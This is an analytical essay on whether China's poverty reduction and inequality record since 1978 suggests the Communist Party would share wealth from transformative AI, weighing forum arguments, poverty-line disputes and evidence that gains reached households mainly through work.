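# Does China's Development Record Since 1978 Show That the Communist Party Would Share the Gains of Transformative AI?

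## The argument from China's development since 1978

In the late 1970s China was one of the poorest countries in the world. Over the next four decades its economy grew faster than almost any other, and extreme poverty there almost vanished. The Chinese Communist Party (the Party) held sole control of the state throughout. Some people argue that if the Party controlled artificial intelligence (AI) systems that could do most of the work people now do for pay, it would spread the resulting wealth widely, because it spread the gains from growth widely before (the development argument). Skeptics reply that the Party shared those gains because growth and revenue depended on citizens' work, so the record is a poor guide to a world where AI does that work instead (the labor-dependence objection).

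### What changed in December 1978

The Party took power in 1949 under Mao Zedong, who led it until his death in 1976. Historians usually date the era of market reform and opening to foreign trade from a meeting of the Party's Central Committee on 18 to 22 December 1978. Deng Xiaoping (1978), a vice-chairman who soon became the country's dominant leader, had told a preparatory conference on 13 December that all Party work was shifting its focus to the "four modernizations" (of agriculture, industry, defense, and science and technology). The Central Committee confirmed the change in its communiqué, reprinted in Beijing Review (2009). After years of mass campaigns against political enemies, the Party would shift its emphasis to "socialist modernization" from 1979.

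The meeting did not introduce markets, though. Most rural people belonged to people's communes, which farmed collectively and divided income by "work points". *The History of “Learning from Dazhai in Agriculture”* (Zhao, 2016) describes how the leaders who prepared the meeting wanted to strengthen the communes and hoped their draft regulations would guide rural policy until 2000. Meanwhile, farmers in some villages had begun to farm by household, which official policy forbade. The Party accepted the practice only after further argument. Freer prices, private firms and foreign investment came step by step in the years that followed.

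The political system changed much less. The Party allows no rival to compete for national power, picks the country's senior officials, commands the army and has final authority over the courts and the press. *China-AI forecasts*, a forum post on Chinese politics and AI, describes how Xi Jinping, the Party's leader since 2012, consolidated personal control over the Party and removed the presidential term limit. A prediction about what the Party would do with AI may therefore be a prediction about one person or a handful of people.

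### Transformative AI and control by one government

Transformative AI is AI that can do most economically valuable work and would change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many writers instead use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), for a system that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks, or superintelligence, for one that far exceeds them.

The usual reason for expecting one government to control transformative AI is that it could win a race to build it. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of a widely read essay series on AI, argues that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) expects the contest between the United States and China to intensify as AGI gets closer. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies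 Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander notes that no country won a lasting lead in electricity or the automobile, since every developed country soon had both. He argues that a six-month lead in AI would be decisive only if AI could improve itself so quickly that the leader gained an era's worth of technological progress almost overnight, and he doubts that it could.

Governments could also take control of the systems from the companies that build them. A commenter called Afterimage expects this in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a thread by Tomás B. (2025) on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. The commenter argues that no state would have let a private company decide how to use the first nuclear bomb.

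Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the race has no finish line. America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and by the society's figures the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. However, the development argument does not depend on whether the race has a finish line. The Party already governs about 1.4 billion people, so even if Chinese companies build transformative AI a few months after American ones, it will have to decide who in China gets the income. If China gained a decisive lead, the Party would also have to decide how much to share with the rest of the world.

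### The argument in five steps

The people who make the development argument seldom set it out in full. It needs at least these steps:

1. Living standards in China rose greatly after 1978, for poor people as well as rich ones. By the usual count, close to 800 million people left extreme poverty.
2. Party policy helped cause the rise.
3. The Party had lasting reasons to raise living standards, such as its socialist beliefs or its need for public support.
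4. Those reasons survive when the economy and the treasury no longer need people's labor.
5. Those reasons extend to the wealth that AI produces.

The third step requires a lasting reason. If Party leaders raised incomes to get through a particular crisis, or because one faction happened to win an internal struggle, their reason ended with that crisis or struggle. A commonly proposed lasting reason is performance legitimacy, which means that people accept a government's right to rule because it delivers results such as rising incomes, rather than because it won elections.

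The fifth step concerns a separate difficulty from the fourth. In the reform era, most households earned their gains by farming, working for wages or running a business, and much of what the Party did was allow this. Income from transformative AI could go first to whoever owns the data centers, and households without work would receive some only if someone gave it to them. A government might want its people to prosper and still dislike paying them when they do no work.

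The labor-dependence objection challenges the fourth step. A skeptic can accept that incomes rose, that the Party deserves much of the credit, and that its reasons for acting stayed the same for forty years. But as long as factories needed workers and the state depended on what they produced, raising living standards also served the Party's own interests. Nobody has yet seen how the Party would treat the whole population if it no longer depended on their labor.

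A skeptic who wins this point removes one reason to expect the Party to share the wealth, but does not show that the Party would keep it. Suppose each of the five steps has an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming that the steps before it are. The chance that all five are true is then about 33 percent. If the fourth step's chance is cut to 40 percent, the total falls to about 16 percent. These invented figures are only the chance that every step in the argument from the record is true. The chance that the Party would share could be higher, because there might be other reasons to expect it to.

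### The debate over a Party-controlled AI future

Most of the direct debate has taken place on LessWrong and on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good. In one question on the EA Forum, an imagined Chinese citizen makes the development argument. The citizen, now a software engineer, comes from a village that once had no electricity, and concludes that Chinese institutions are more trustworthy for the future of humanity. This version includes the first three steps of the argument but leaves the fourth and fifth unstated.

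The fullest treatment is *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (2025), an EA Forum post by OscarD, who works on international AI governance and disclaims any special expertise on China. OscarD tentatively expects the average person in such a future to have a fairly high level of welfare, but bases almost none of the reasoning on the reform-era record. OscarD argues that a Party secure in power would have less reason to police speech, but concedes that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed control even when firmly entrenched. OscarD also argues that a superintelligent planner could avoid blunders on the scale of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign of 1958, and that the persecution of minorities would count for little in a total taken over trillions of future people. This last argument will persuade only readers who share the post's broadly utilitarian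 way of adding up welfare.

In the same post, OscarD predicts the loss of most of the future's potential value. He thinks the best futures would require moral ideas that nobody has had yet, and that open societies are better at producing such ideas and taking them seriously. Welfare could thus be high and widely shared even if the outcome fell far short of what was possible.

Joseph_Chu, a commenter under OscarD's post, addresses sharing more directly. Joseph_Chu thinks that because the Party is at least nominally communist, it is more likely to spread the benefits of AGI evenly than the owners of AI companies, who might leave everyone else to live on a basic income that the owners could withdraw at will. Joseph_Chu adds that the Party might instead monopolize the benefits. This argument from ideology bears on the third step, and its strength depends on evidence that the ideology guides what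 the Party does with money.

OscarD's reply to this comment raises the labor-dependence objection that once people are no longer economically useful, the state may look after their interests less unless they keep political power, which requires democracy. OscarD still thinks the Party would probably care enough to distribute some of the benefits, but is unsure, and would be more surprised if the United States let its people fall into great deprivation than if China did.

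Other writers expect the Party to share the gains for reasons unrelated to its development record. Bayesian Investor's *Beating China to ASI* (2025) argues that a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would gain little from hurting people, so a little altruism would be enough for things to turn out well. Bayesian Investor adds that most Party members believe their own rhetoric about a workers' paradise. Astral Codex Ten argues that after an extreme acceleration of technology, there would be too much wealth for its division to matter, and Xi would do about as well as an American leader. An EA Forum commenter, enterthewoods, points to dictator games, experiments in which one player decides how much of a sum to give another. Players often give something away for no return, though the commenter admits not knowing what players would do with enormous sums.

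These arguments share a weakness, which is that a ruler whom nobody can threaten has less reason to put people in camps but also less reason to please them. Security from revolt therefore supports the fear of neglect as much as the hope for milder rule. The claim that wealth would be too plentiful to fight over holds only for the most extreme forms of AI. After a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, the government would still have to choose between spending on households and spending on weapons and industry.

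A LessWrong post of 3 June 2026 proposes a more concrete test, which is to predict how a country would distribute future abundance from how it distributes the abundance it has now. The author applies the test to the United States, concludes that its leaders would probably not share AI wealth fairly, and expects AI to help lock in an oligarchy. The author does not apply the test to China, and says only that a Chinese oligarchy might be worse in a number of ways. A year earlier, a commenter called sammyboiz had argued similarly in Tomás B.'s thread, contrasting stagnant American wages with a Party that supposedly has capitalism under control, while admitting to knowing little about Xi's administration.

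In these discussions, Jackson Wagner, who answered sammyboiz in the same thread, comes closest to applying the test to China. Wagner thinks Xi really believes in parts of the socialist dream, and cites the campaign for common prosperity, the Party's stated goal of narrowing gaps in income and wealth. But Wagner also points to Xi's hostility to "welfarism", meaning welfare generous enough, in Xi's view, to breed idleness and strain public finances. Wagner adds that in downturns China has preferred funding strategic industries such as nuclear power and aerospace to helping consumers buy more. It is unclear why Chinese leaders hold back. AI wealth could remove the obstacle if they fear for the budget, but it would change little if they think handouts make people idle.

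Wagner gives no figures, so the LessWrong test remains incomplete. It also measures redistribution rather than growth. A country whose growth raises nearly everyone's income while its government redistributes little would look good by the development argument but poor by this test. The most informative figures would cover people who already contribute little labor, because AI might put everyone else in their position.

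The participants have also tried to compare well-being directly. Arepo, another commenter on OscarD's post, noted that China ranked 68th of 147 countries in the World Happiness Report, scoring 5.9 to Taiwan's 6.7. Joseph_Chu replied that China came first in a 2023 survey by the polling company Ipsos. A third commenter pointed out that Ipsos had used an online sample, which tends to miss the poorer half of the population, and Joseph_Chu accepted the correction.

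### The start date and the people left out

A record that begins in 1978 omits the first 29 years of Party rule, including the Cultural Revolution and the Great Leap Forward, which led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Zhao notes that many people in the countryside were still going hungry just before the December 1978 meeting. The choice of date affects how large the achievement appears, because the Party was partly responsible for the low starting point. One critic on the EA Forum attributed most of the later growth to a return to normal government from a very low base. Others replied that reform does not guarantee growth, citing Russia.

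Defenders can say that the Party after 1978 was in effect a different government with different aims, so the earlier years are irrelevant. This is partly right, but it weakens the third step, which requires lasting reasons. If the Party's aims changed so completely within a few years of one leader's death, they could change again. The commenter titotal similarly argues against OscarD that the outlook of China's leaders has changed massively several times in a century, so nobody should treat today's values as fixed. OscarD answers that a ruler might use superintelligence to lock values in. In that case the outcome would depend heavily on who led the Party at the time, and an average over forty years would be of limited help.

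Bayesian Investor offers another reason to discount the Mao years. Officials reported miraculous harvests to please Mao, and an AI adviser would have less need to lie. More honest advice may well reduce the danger of another accidental famine, but it does not bear on whether a well-informed leader would choose to share the gains from AI.

The record also concerns Chinese citizens, who are about one in six of the world's people. Tomás B., who is neither American nor Chinese, asked what life would be like for a non-citizen under either country's AI, and poverty reduction inside China is not evidence about that. Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, tries to reassure outsiders by claiming that China has never attacked a country that it does not border. That claim is relevant to the fear of conquest, but not to whether foreigners would receive any of the wealth. The forum evidence on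 generosity is limited. OscarD cites a ranking of 24 large countries in which China came last for charitable giving, at 0.03 percent of GDP against 1.44 percent in the United States, but puts little weight on it. Joseph_Chu explains part of the gap by the Chinese expectation that families or the government will provide such help. When Joseph_Chu asked some Chinese nationals to give to a charity that fights malaria abroad, they usually replied that this was the local government's job.

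## How far poverty fell and who gained most

The development argument starts from a rise in living standards that reached poor people as well as rich ones. The evidence comes mostly from counts of people with incomes below a poverty line and estimates of how the country's income was divided between rich and poor. Economists broadly agree that extreme poverty in China is now rare, but they disagree about how common it was when the reforms began and whether it rose in the 1990s.

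### Counting people below a line

A poverty line is the level of income or spending below which a person counts as poor. Countries set their own lines, and richer ones set them higher, so the World Bank uses a single international line to measure extreme poverty across the world. The idea dates from 1990, when researchers found that the national lines of six very poor countries were each worth about a dollar a day. The Bank has since raised the line several times to keep up with prices and with what the poorest countries regard as a minimum.

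Using a single poverty line across countries requires a way to compare currencies. Market exchange rates are a poor guide because a dollar changed into yuan buys more in China than it would in the United States, where most services cost more. Statisticians therefore collect prices for a standard set of goods and services in each country and work out the exchange rate at which the set would cost the same everywhere. They call this rate purchasing power parity (PPP). A Chinese person living on $1.90 a day in 2011 PPP dollars could buy roughly what $1.90 bought in the United States in 2011. This is a very low standard. Britain's poverty line is about ten times the current international line, according to Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025).

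The figure of 800 million people is based on a poverty line of $1.90 a day. According to *Four Decades of Poverty Reduction in China* (2022), which the World Bank wrote jointly with a research center of the State Council (China's cabinet), the share of Chinese people below that line fell from 88.1 percent in 1981 to 0.3 percent in 2018. The number of people below it fell by close to 800 million, almost three-quarters of the global decline.

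Measured by China's national poverty line, the number of poor people fell by a similar total, 770 million. The line, known as the 2010 standard, is 2,300 yuan a year at 2010 prices, or about $2.30 a day in PPP terms. It applies only to rural people, because officials have long regarded urban poverty as negligible. *Rural Poverty Reduction and Economic Transformation in China* (Lugo, Niu and Yemtsov, 2021) reports that 96.2 percent of rural people were below the line in 1980 and 0.6 percent in 2019. In February 2021, after a campaign aimed at the remaining poor households, the government declared that it had eliminated rural extreme poverty.

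The 96 percent figure applies the 2010 standard to 1980, so it means that almost all rural people then had less than the government of 2010 thought a person needed. The official line of that period was lower, worth only $0.98 a day, and its replacement in 2008 was worth $1.30. Poverty also fell throughout by those lower lines, but progress slowed noticeably between the late 1990s and the mid-2000s.

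Higher poverty lines show a slower fall. The World Bank also publishes results at $3.20 and $5.50 a day, which are typical national lines in lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income countries. Poverty in China fell quickly at both, but according to the joint study, a significant number of people still had incomes below the upper-middle-income line, the relevant one for a country as rich as China had become. The economists Chen and Ravallion use lines that rise with average income, though less than proportionally. By that measure, according to Lugo and colleagues, poverty fell only from 24 percent in 1985 to 16 percent in 2013. People's expectations rise with the incomes around them, so this measure may be closer to how poor people in China see their own position.

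In June 2025 the World Bank raised its international poverty line from $2.15 a day in 2017 prices to $3.00 in 2021 prices. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) explains that staff converted the national lines of 23 low-income countries into PPP dollars and rounded the median, Burkina Faso's $3.04. American inflation accounts for about 11 percentage points of the 40 percent increase. Most of the rest came from poor countries that had improved their household surveys and raised their own lines.

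The change raised the estimated global rate of extreme poverty by 6 percentage points for 1990 but by only 1.5 points for 2022. The World Bank attributes the larger revision for the early years mainly to East Asia, especially China. The new line makes China's progress since 1990 look larger because it adds many more people to the count of the poor at the start of the period than at the end.

All these counts depend on data from the Chinese government. The National Bureau of Statistics gives the World Bank tables of average household spending for each twentieth of the urban and rural populations, and the Bank calculates poverty rates from them. A body under the State Council also helped write the best-known study of the results. These are reasons for some caution, but measures that don't depend on a poverty line also improved. According to the same study, between 1978 and 2019 life expectancy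 rose from 66 to 77 years and infant deaths fell from 52 to 6.8 per thousand.

### The price of basic needs

China's life expectancy in 1978 was 66, far above that of most developing countries, which is surprising if nearly nine in ten of its people lived in extreme poverty. Sullivan, Moatsos and Hickel (2023) argue in *Capitalist reforms and extreme poverty in China* that this poverty rate is wrong. It relies on purchasing power parity (PPP) rates, which reflect prices across the whole economy, including airline tickets and sports cars, whereas poor people spend most of their money on food, fuel and housing. In 1980 the Chinese state set nearly all retail prices and kept necessities cheap by charging more for luxuries, so $1.90 a day would have bought more necessities in China than in India or Brazil.

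Their alternative comes from the economic historian Robert Allen, who priced a basket of basic needs in each country rather than using one poverty line for all of them. The basket provides 2,100 calories, 50 grams of protein and 34 grams of fat a day, plus some vitamins and minerals, clothing, heating and three square meters of housing. A computer program finds the cheapest diet that meets the food requirements at local prices. The cost of the whole basket is the poverty line for that country and year. Sullivan and colleagues take incomes from the same World Bank database as everyone else, so the dispute is about prices, not incomes.

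By this method, 13 percent of Chinese people were extremely poor in 1981 and 0.2 percent in 1990. The average for the decade was 5.6 percent, compared with 51 percent in India, 36.5 percent in Indonesia and 29.5 percent in Brazil. Then the basket's cost rose from $0.35 a day in 1990 to $2.70 in 1995, in PPP dollars. The government had raised rents in state housing, and in 1992 it removed price controls on grain, clothing and coal. The estimated poverty rate reached 68 percent in 1995, then fell to 5.4 percent by 2018, close to its 1980s average. The researchers had food prices only up to 2014 and assumed that food prices then rose in line with other prices.

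Sullivan and colleagues check these results against measures of health, schooling and living conditions in China, India, Indonesia, Brazil and Mexico in 1981 and 1990. China comes first or second in 25 of 29 comparisons. In 1981, 45 of every thousand infants died in China and 112 in India, even though the World Bank's line puts the poverty rate at 88 percent in China and 59 percent in India. This is good evidence that the dollar line exaggerates how badly off Chinese people were relative to people elsewhere. The problem also arises in market economies. The India Forum (2025) cites European Commission research which found that the cost of a comparable standard of living varied considerably between EU countries, even after adjustment for purchasing power.

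### Replies to the basket estimates

One of the most serious objections comes from Moatsos, a co-author of the 2023 paper. His *Global extreme poverty*, published two years earlier, contains the basket estimates that the paper relies on, and it calls the near-zero rate for 1990 "unrealistic". In a planned economy, goods may be unavailable at the official price. He also had no direct prices for non-food items, so he estimated them as a markup on food prices. Where the state holds food prices down, that markup may be far too small.

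In a second calculation, Moatsos held the non-food prices of 1990 to 1994 at their 1995 level, which put nearly 100 percent of the population in extreme poverty in 1990. He published the average of the two results but said that averaging two unrealistic scenarios was far from solving the problem. He gave the East Asian data for 1980 and 1990 his lowest quality grade.

| Share of Chinese people in extreme poverty | 1980 or 1981 | 1990 | 2018 |
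|---|---|---|---|
| Income below $1.90 a day | 88% | 66% | 0.3% |
| Basket of basic needs at official prices | 13% | 0.2% | 5.4% |
| Average of the low and high basket estimates | 53% | 42% | 5% |

The 2023 paper answers both of these doubts. Most urban families spent only 1 to 3 percent of their income on rent until 1990, and the state also sold coal and cloth cheaply, so applying 1995 prices to earlier years makes little sense. On shortages, the three researchers argue that low death rates show that people did get the goods. This is convincing as a comparison with India, but less so as support for a poverty rate close to zero. China's food supply in 1981 came to only 103 percent of basic calorie needs, which left almost nothing for waste or unequal distribution. The researchers also calculate that poorer Chinese people could afford up to five baskets each in the 1980s, but concede that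 rationing would probably have stopped them from buying that many.

A blog post, *An extraordinary (but weak) claim about China's poverty reduction performance* (2024), objects that the paper compares China with other countries but not with its own past. Between 1981 and 1990, literacy in China rose from 66 to 78 percent, life expectancy from 67 to 69 years, and the food supply from 103 to 119 percent of basic needs. Both methods find that poverty fell in that decade, so these gains do not help show which method is more accurate. The methods disagree most about the early 1990s. If two-thirds of the population had lost the ability to buy basic necessities within five years, malnutrition and death rates should have risen, but the paper does not check its estimates for those years against health or nutrition data.

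Another problem is that the index Sullivan and colleagues use to show that the prices of necessities rose faster than other prices covers only cities. Most Chinese people at the time lived in villages, and many grew their own food. Higher grain prices would have hurt these families less than they hurt city workers, and would have helped those with grain to sell.

The 68 percent estimate is therefore hard to accept at face value. It is also hard to believe that Chinese people in 1981 were poorer than Indians in ways that affected their survival. It seems safest to treat the 800 million as people whose measured incomes rose above a low threshold, many of whom already had basic health care and a ration of cheap grain. By both methods, extreme poverty was rare by 2018, and incomes well above subsistence had become common. The first step of the development argument holds up, though poor people's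 lives changed less than the headline number suggests.

If Sullivan and colleagues are even partly right, the episode is also evidence about how far people could rely on the Party's guarantees. The Party had protected poor people directly, through rationing and low rents, and it withdrew much of that protection within a few years while the economy was growing fast. The researchers credit the later recovery partly to a shortage of workers, which gave workers more power to bargain over pay.

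### Who gained most

Rich people gained much more than poor people, though not in every decade. Lugo and colleagues find that in the 1980s incomes grew by 6 to 8 percent a year for most of the population. In the 1990s and 2000s spending grew significantly faster among richer households than among the bottom half, and after 2010 the pattern reversed. The Gini index runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one person has all of it. China's rose from 30 in the mid-1980s to 49.1 in 2008, then fell to 46.2 in 2015 and was 46.5 in 2019.

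Household surveys tend to miss the incomes of very rich people. Piketty, Yang and Zucman (2019), in *Capital Accumulation, Private Property, and Rising Inequality in China, 1978–2015*, combined the surveys with tax data and national accounts and found much higher inequality than in the official figures. The top tenth of the population received 27 percent of national income in 1978 and 41 percent in 2015, while the bottom half's share fell from 27 percent to 15 percent. Inequality in China was about the same as in the Nordic countries in 1978 and was approaching the US level by 2015.

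The bottom half's income grew substantially even though its share of national income fell from 27 to 15 percent. In a column on the same research, Piketty and colleagues report that real national income per adult grew more than eightfold over the period. If it became nine times as large, the bottom half's average income became five times as large (9 × 15 ÷ 27). The top tenth's share rose from 27 to 41 percent, so its average income became nearly fourteen times as large (9 × 41 ÷ 27). On the same assumption, the top tenth received about 43 percent of the additional income and the bottom half about 13.5 percent.

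*The Rise of Wealth, Private Property, and Income Inequality in China*, a brief from the Stanford research center SCCEI, gives the same fivefold figure and adds that the income of the bottom half of Americans fell by 1 percent over those years. A defender of the Party can fairly point to this contrast, but China started much poorer, and poor countries can grow quickly by adopting technology that rich ones already use.

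The fivefold gain also depends on the choice of prices. Piketty and colleagues adjust incomes for the general price level. Sullivan and colleagues instead measure incomes by how many baskets of basic needs they could buy. By that measure, the income of the bottom half collapsed in the early 1990s and had still not returned to its earlier peak by 2018. The doubts about official prices in the 1980s apply here too, because the peak came when people could not buy everything their money should have covered at those prices.

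Many people remained far from comfortable. At a press conference in May 2020, Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said that 600 million people had a monthly income of barely 1,000 yuan (about $140), which was "not even enough to rent a room in a medium Chinese city", according to the transcript published by China Daily. Li put the average disposable income at 30,000 yuan a year, or 2,500 a month, so more than two-fifths of the population were living on about 40 percent of the average. The remark is compatible with the poverty statistics, though some readers took it as a refutation, because a person could leave extreme poverty by the government's definition and still be unable to afford a room in a city. An income of 12,000 yuan a year is about five times the 2010 standard, before adjusting for a decade of inflation.

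Inequality has not returned to its level of the 1980s. Asia Society's *Can Beijing Contain Public Frustration over High Inequality*, an outlook for 2026, says inequality peaked in 2008 and has declined somewhat since, but still calls China deeply unequal. It cites a 2024 list on which China had 814 dollar billionaires and the United States 800. Before 2014, most people in national surveys blamed inequality on individual failings, but by 2023 a majority blamed unequal opportunity, corruption or the weak economy.

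### How small a share would leave the bottom half worse off

The same arithmetic applies to transformative AI. Suppose AI made average income in China ten times as large, starting from the 2015 distribution, in which the bottom half received 15 percent of income. The bottom half would have the same income as before if its share fell to 1.5 percent, and less if its share fell further. To repeat its fivefold gain of the reform era, it would need a 7.5 percent share.

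The bottom half's share of income fell by 12 percentage points over 37 years in which its members could earn wages, and it would have to fall another 13.5 points to reach the break-even point. Without wages, that could happen quickly, because wealth in China is even more concentrated than income. The top tenth held 67 percent of wealth in 2015, according to SCCEI.

The Chinese state could keep the bottom half's income exactly where it was by giving it 1.5 percent of national income, and it would have the means, since it still held about 30 percent of national wealth in 2015. But the average person in the bottom half would then have 3 percent of the national average income, compared with 30 percent in 2015. The Party could truthfully say that the bottom half had not become poorer on average, even though almost all the gains from AI had gone to other people or to the state.

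The break-even share would be higher if AI raised output less; if average income doubled, it would be 7.5 percent. It would also be higher if necessities became more expensive relative to everything else, as they did in the early 1990s. AI might make software and manufactured goods very cheap but do little to increase the supply of land in large cities, so a family whose income kept up with average prices could still fall behind on its rent.

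## What caused the gains and how they reached households

The second step of the development argument is that Party policy helped cause the rise in living standards. Even if the government deserves full credit for the boom, people may have gained only through their work. The labor-dependence objection concerns how the money reached them, whether as harvests, wages and profits or as payments from the state.

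### From communes to export factories

The state required each commune to sell it a quota of the harvest at a low price so that it could feed the cities cheaply. Members shared the rest, so a family that worked harder gained almost nothing. Under the household responsibility system, which replaced the communes, each family farmed its own allotment of land, delivered a fixed quota and kept or sold everything else. According to the World Bank, about 94 percent of rural households farmed this way by the end of 1983. Studies attribute 30 to 50 percent of the growth in farm output between 1978 and 1984 to the switch to household farming. The state also raised the prices it paid for farm products by 428 percent from 1978 to 1995, while the prices of industrial goods sold in the countryside rose by 175 percent.

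More productive farms needed fewer workers, and many of the displaced workers found jobs near home in township and village enterprises, rural firms that local officials often ran. The number of these firms grew from 1.5 million in 1978 to 23 million in 1996, and their share of rural employment rose from 9 to 28 percent. The firms made consumer goods that were in short supply, and local governments could keep much of the tax the firms paid.

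Moving to a city was harder, because the household registration system (hukou) ties many public benefits to a person's registered place of origin. The government loosened the rules as coastal factories needed more workers. By 2018, China had 288 million rural migrant workers, 172 million of them outside their home townships, according to official statistics reported by Lugo and colleagues. Migrants tend to be more capable than those who stay, so simply comparing incomes would exaggerate the benefit of leaving. One study cited by the World Bank corrects for this and finds that having a migrant in the family raised income per person by 8.5 to 13 percent. Employers and city governments gained too, since limits on migrants' access to urban services kept labor costs and public spending down.

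In the late 1990s, many township enterprises and less important state firms became private companies. Some new owners had little schooling. Xie Dewu, from a poor family in Zhejiang province, left school after lower secondary and spent five years making valve parts in a family workshop. He founded his own company in 2008, and ten years later its annual output was 40 million yuan. Most people, however, became employees. Paid employment rose from 45 percent of all jobs in 1988 to 73 percent in 2013.

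China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, which gave its exporters more secure access to foreign markets. Foreign trade grew from about 40 percent of GDP in 2000 to 64 percent in 2005, and industry added 75 million jobs between 2002 and 2012. Several estimates suggest that China passed the Lewis turning point around 2007. This is the point at which farms have few spare workers left and factories have to raise wages to attract more. The median monthly wage more than tripled in real terms between 2002 and 2013. *Rural Economy Outcomes in China After Two Decades of Policy Reform* (Bowles, Chang and Dong) reports a major shift from farming to industrial wage work between 1991 and 2011, with large gains in average real earnings.

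All of these changes raised incomes by making people's work more valuable or by letting them keep more of what it produced.

### Which growth helped poor people most

In *China's (uneven) progress against poverty* (2007), Martin Ravallion and Shaohua Chen, then at the World Bank, tested whether the fall in poverty depended on which sectors grew. They related the yearly fall in poverty to growth in farming, industry and services, weighting each sector's growth by its share of the economy. Growth in farming did about four times as much to reduce poverty as growth in industry or services that added the same amount to the economy. An article on their research published by the IMF (2004) attributes about three-quarters of the poverty reduction of the 1980s and 1990s to gains among rural people, including the money that migrants sent home.

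The timing supports the same conclusion. Ravallion's *Are There Lessons for Africa from China's Success against Poverty?* (2008) reports that two-thirds of the fall in the number of people living on less than about $1 a day between 1981 and 2004 took place by 1987, and 40 percent in the first three years. Foreign investment came too late to explain most of the fall, as 80 percent of it arrived from 1995 onward, when only 15 percent of the fall remained. Trade also seems to have had little immediate effect, since year-to-year changes in trade and poverty were uncorrelated. A separate study of the tariff cuts before WTO entry found that they raised average household income but reduced poverty only slightly.

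Factories played a larger role in reducing poverty when it is measured against a higher poverty line. By the official 2010 standard, the number of poor rural people fell by 112 million between 1978 and 1990 and by 296 million between 2000 and 2010, when industry was hiring fastest. Farm reform brought hundreds of millions of people above a very low threshold, and later growth, much of it outside farming, brought them above a higher one. Ravallion's data also end in 2004, too early to include most of the export boom.

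Poverty fell less than half as fast in inland provinces as on the coast. After 1985 farm growth slowed from 7.5 percent a year to under 4 percent, while industry kept growing at about 12 percent. Ravallion and Chen calculate that if the same total growth had been evenly balanced across sectors, the poverty rate would have reached 10 percent in ten years instead of twenty, though they doubt that such balance was possible. Using provincial data, Montalvo and Ravallion (2010), in *The pattern of growth and poverty reduction in China*, find that the imbalance between sectors, but not between regions, held back poverty reduction.

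Ravallion finds little evidence that the imbalance was necessary for rapid growth. Average household income grew fastest in 1981–85 and 1995–98, when inequality was falling. Incomes also did not grow faster in the provinces where growth would have done most to reduce national poverty. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Party consistently steered growth toward poor people.

The early farm reforms helped poor people enormously, partly because most of them were farmers. Ravallion thinks many national leaders wanted to help the rural poor, but he also traces the reforms to a food crisis that had begun to affect the cities. Leaders may have acted for both reasons, but only a lasting wish to help would support the third step of the development argument.

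### Pay for work and public transfers

The most direct evidence on how the gains reached households comes from Lugo and colleagues, who estimated how much each source of household income contributed to the fall in rural poverty. They used surveys from 1988, 1995, 2002, 2007, 2013 and 2018, and divided income into farm, industrial and service earnings, transfers, and property income. For each pair of surveys, they replaced the earlier value of one source with its later value, kept the others the same, and recalculated the poverty rate. Because the result depends on which source changes first, they averaged the results over every possible order.

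They also counted the share of adults in each household. As birth rates fell, families had fewer children to support for each person who could earn.

| Period | Rural poverty rate at the end | What lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–1995 | 40%, down from 61% | Mainly farm earnings; more adults per household contributed 7 points |
| 1995–2002 | 26% | Earnings from industry and services, about half; more adults, just over a tenth |
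| 2002–2007 | 14% | Mainly earnings from industry and services; more adults, about a third |
| 2007–2013 | Below 10% | Mainly transfers from relatives and the state; more adults, 2 of 4.6 points |
| 2013–2018 | Close to zero | Transfers, mostly public, almost half; more adults, about half |

The method is a form of accounting, so it cannot show why each source of income grew. If the government built a road that let a farmer sell vegetables in town, the gain would appear as farm earnings. The estimates therefore understate the state's contribution, but they do show how much of the gain people received through work.

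Until 2007, the largest part of the gains came from work. In later years transfers appear as the main source, but those figures are harder to interpret because "transfers" include money from relatives. From 2013 the surveys no longer counted long-term migrants as members of their rural households, so the money they sent home was recorded as a transfer instead of household earnings. Transfers remained the main source after Lugo and colleagues adjusted the 2007 data to make the two surveys more comparable.

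They also reprint a calculation for 2013 that separates private transfers from public ones. Without any transfers, 24.7 percent of rural people would have been poor. Private transfers, mostly from migrants who could send money because they had jobs, cut the rate to 12.7 percent. Public transfers cut it further to 8.4 percent, so private transfers reduced rural poverty almost three times as much. Pensions accounted for half of the public effect. The minimum living allowance (dibao), the state's main cash benefit for poor households, lowered poverty by only 0.6 percentage points.

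Public transfers mattered more afterward, growing from 10 to 20 percent of the income of the poorest fifth of rural households between 2013 and 2018. Most of the remaining poor lived in remote areas with few links to the wider economy and no longer benefited from rising wages. The state's increased support for them is the best evidence in the decomposition for the development argument.

But these payments came late and reached relatively few of the people who left poverty. By the official poverty line, 770 million rural people were poor in 1978, 166 million in 2010 and 6 million in 2019. Even if public transfers had caused the whole fall after 2010, they would account for only about a fifth of the fall since 1978. In the decomposition, they account for less than half of the fall in the last five or six years of the period.

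The income gain from having more adults per household also depended on work, since an extra adult without a job is one more person to support. If AI removed most paid work, households would lose this gain along with wages and remittances.

Defenders of the Party can point out that, besides letting people work, it invested in irrigation, crop research, schools and roads, and in 2006 abolished farm taxes that had taken 5 to 7 percent of the value farmers added. It also ran programs for poor counties. One study cited by Lugo and colleagues compared counties on either side of the cutoff for a program that ran from 1994 to 2000, and found that it raised rural incomes by about 38 percent. Another found that later programs, on which spending had doubled since 2011, had a relatively small effect on poverty.

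The Party directed public money to poor areas while they were still poor, which weakens the claim that it merely stood aside. But most of this spending made workers more productive, so a government that needed growth would have had reason to pay for it anyway. Pensions and cash benefits are better evidence of what the Party would do for people whose work it did not need, and they played little part in the countryside until the late 2000s.

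### How much credit the Party deserves

Some of the growth after 1978 may have repaired damage the Party had done. *Poverty in China since 1950* (Ravallion 2021) estimates how much by comparing China with Taiwan and South Korea. All three were very poor in 1950 and shared many cultural traditions. Taiwan and South Korea kept family farms, redistributed land, invested in schooling and promoted exports under strong governments, while China collectivized its farms and put heavy industry first.

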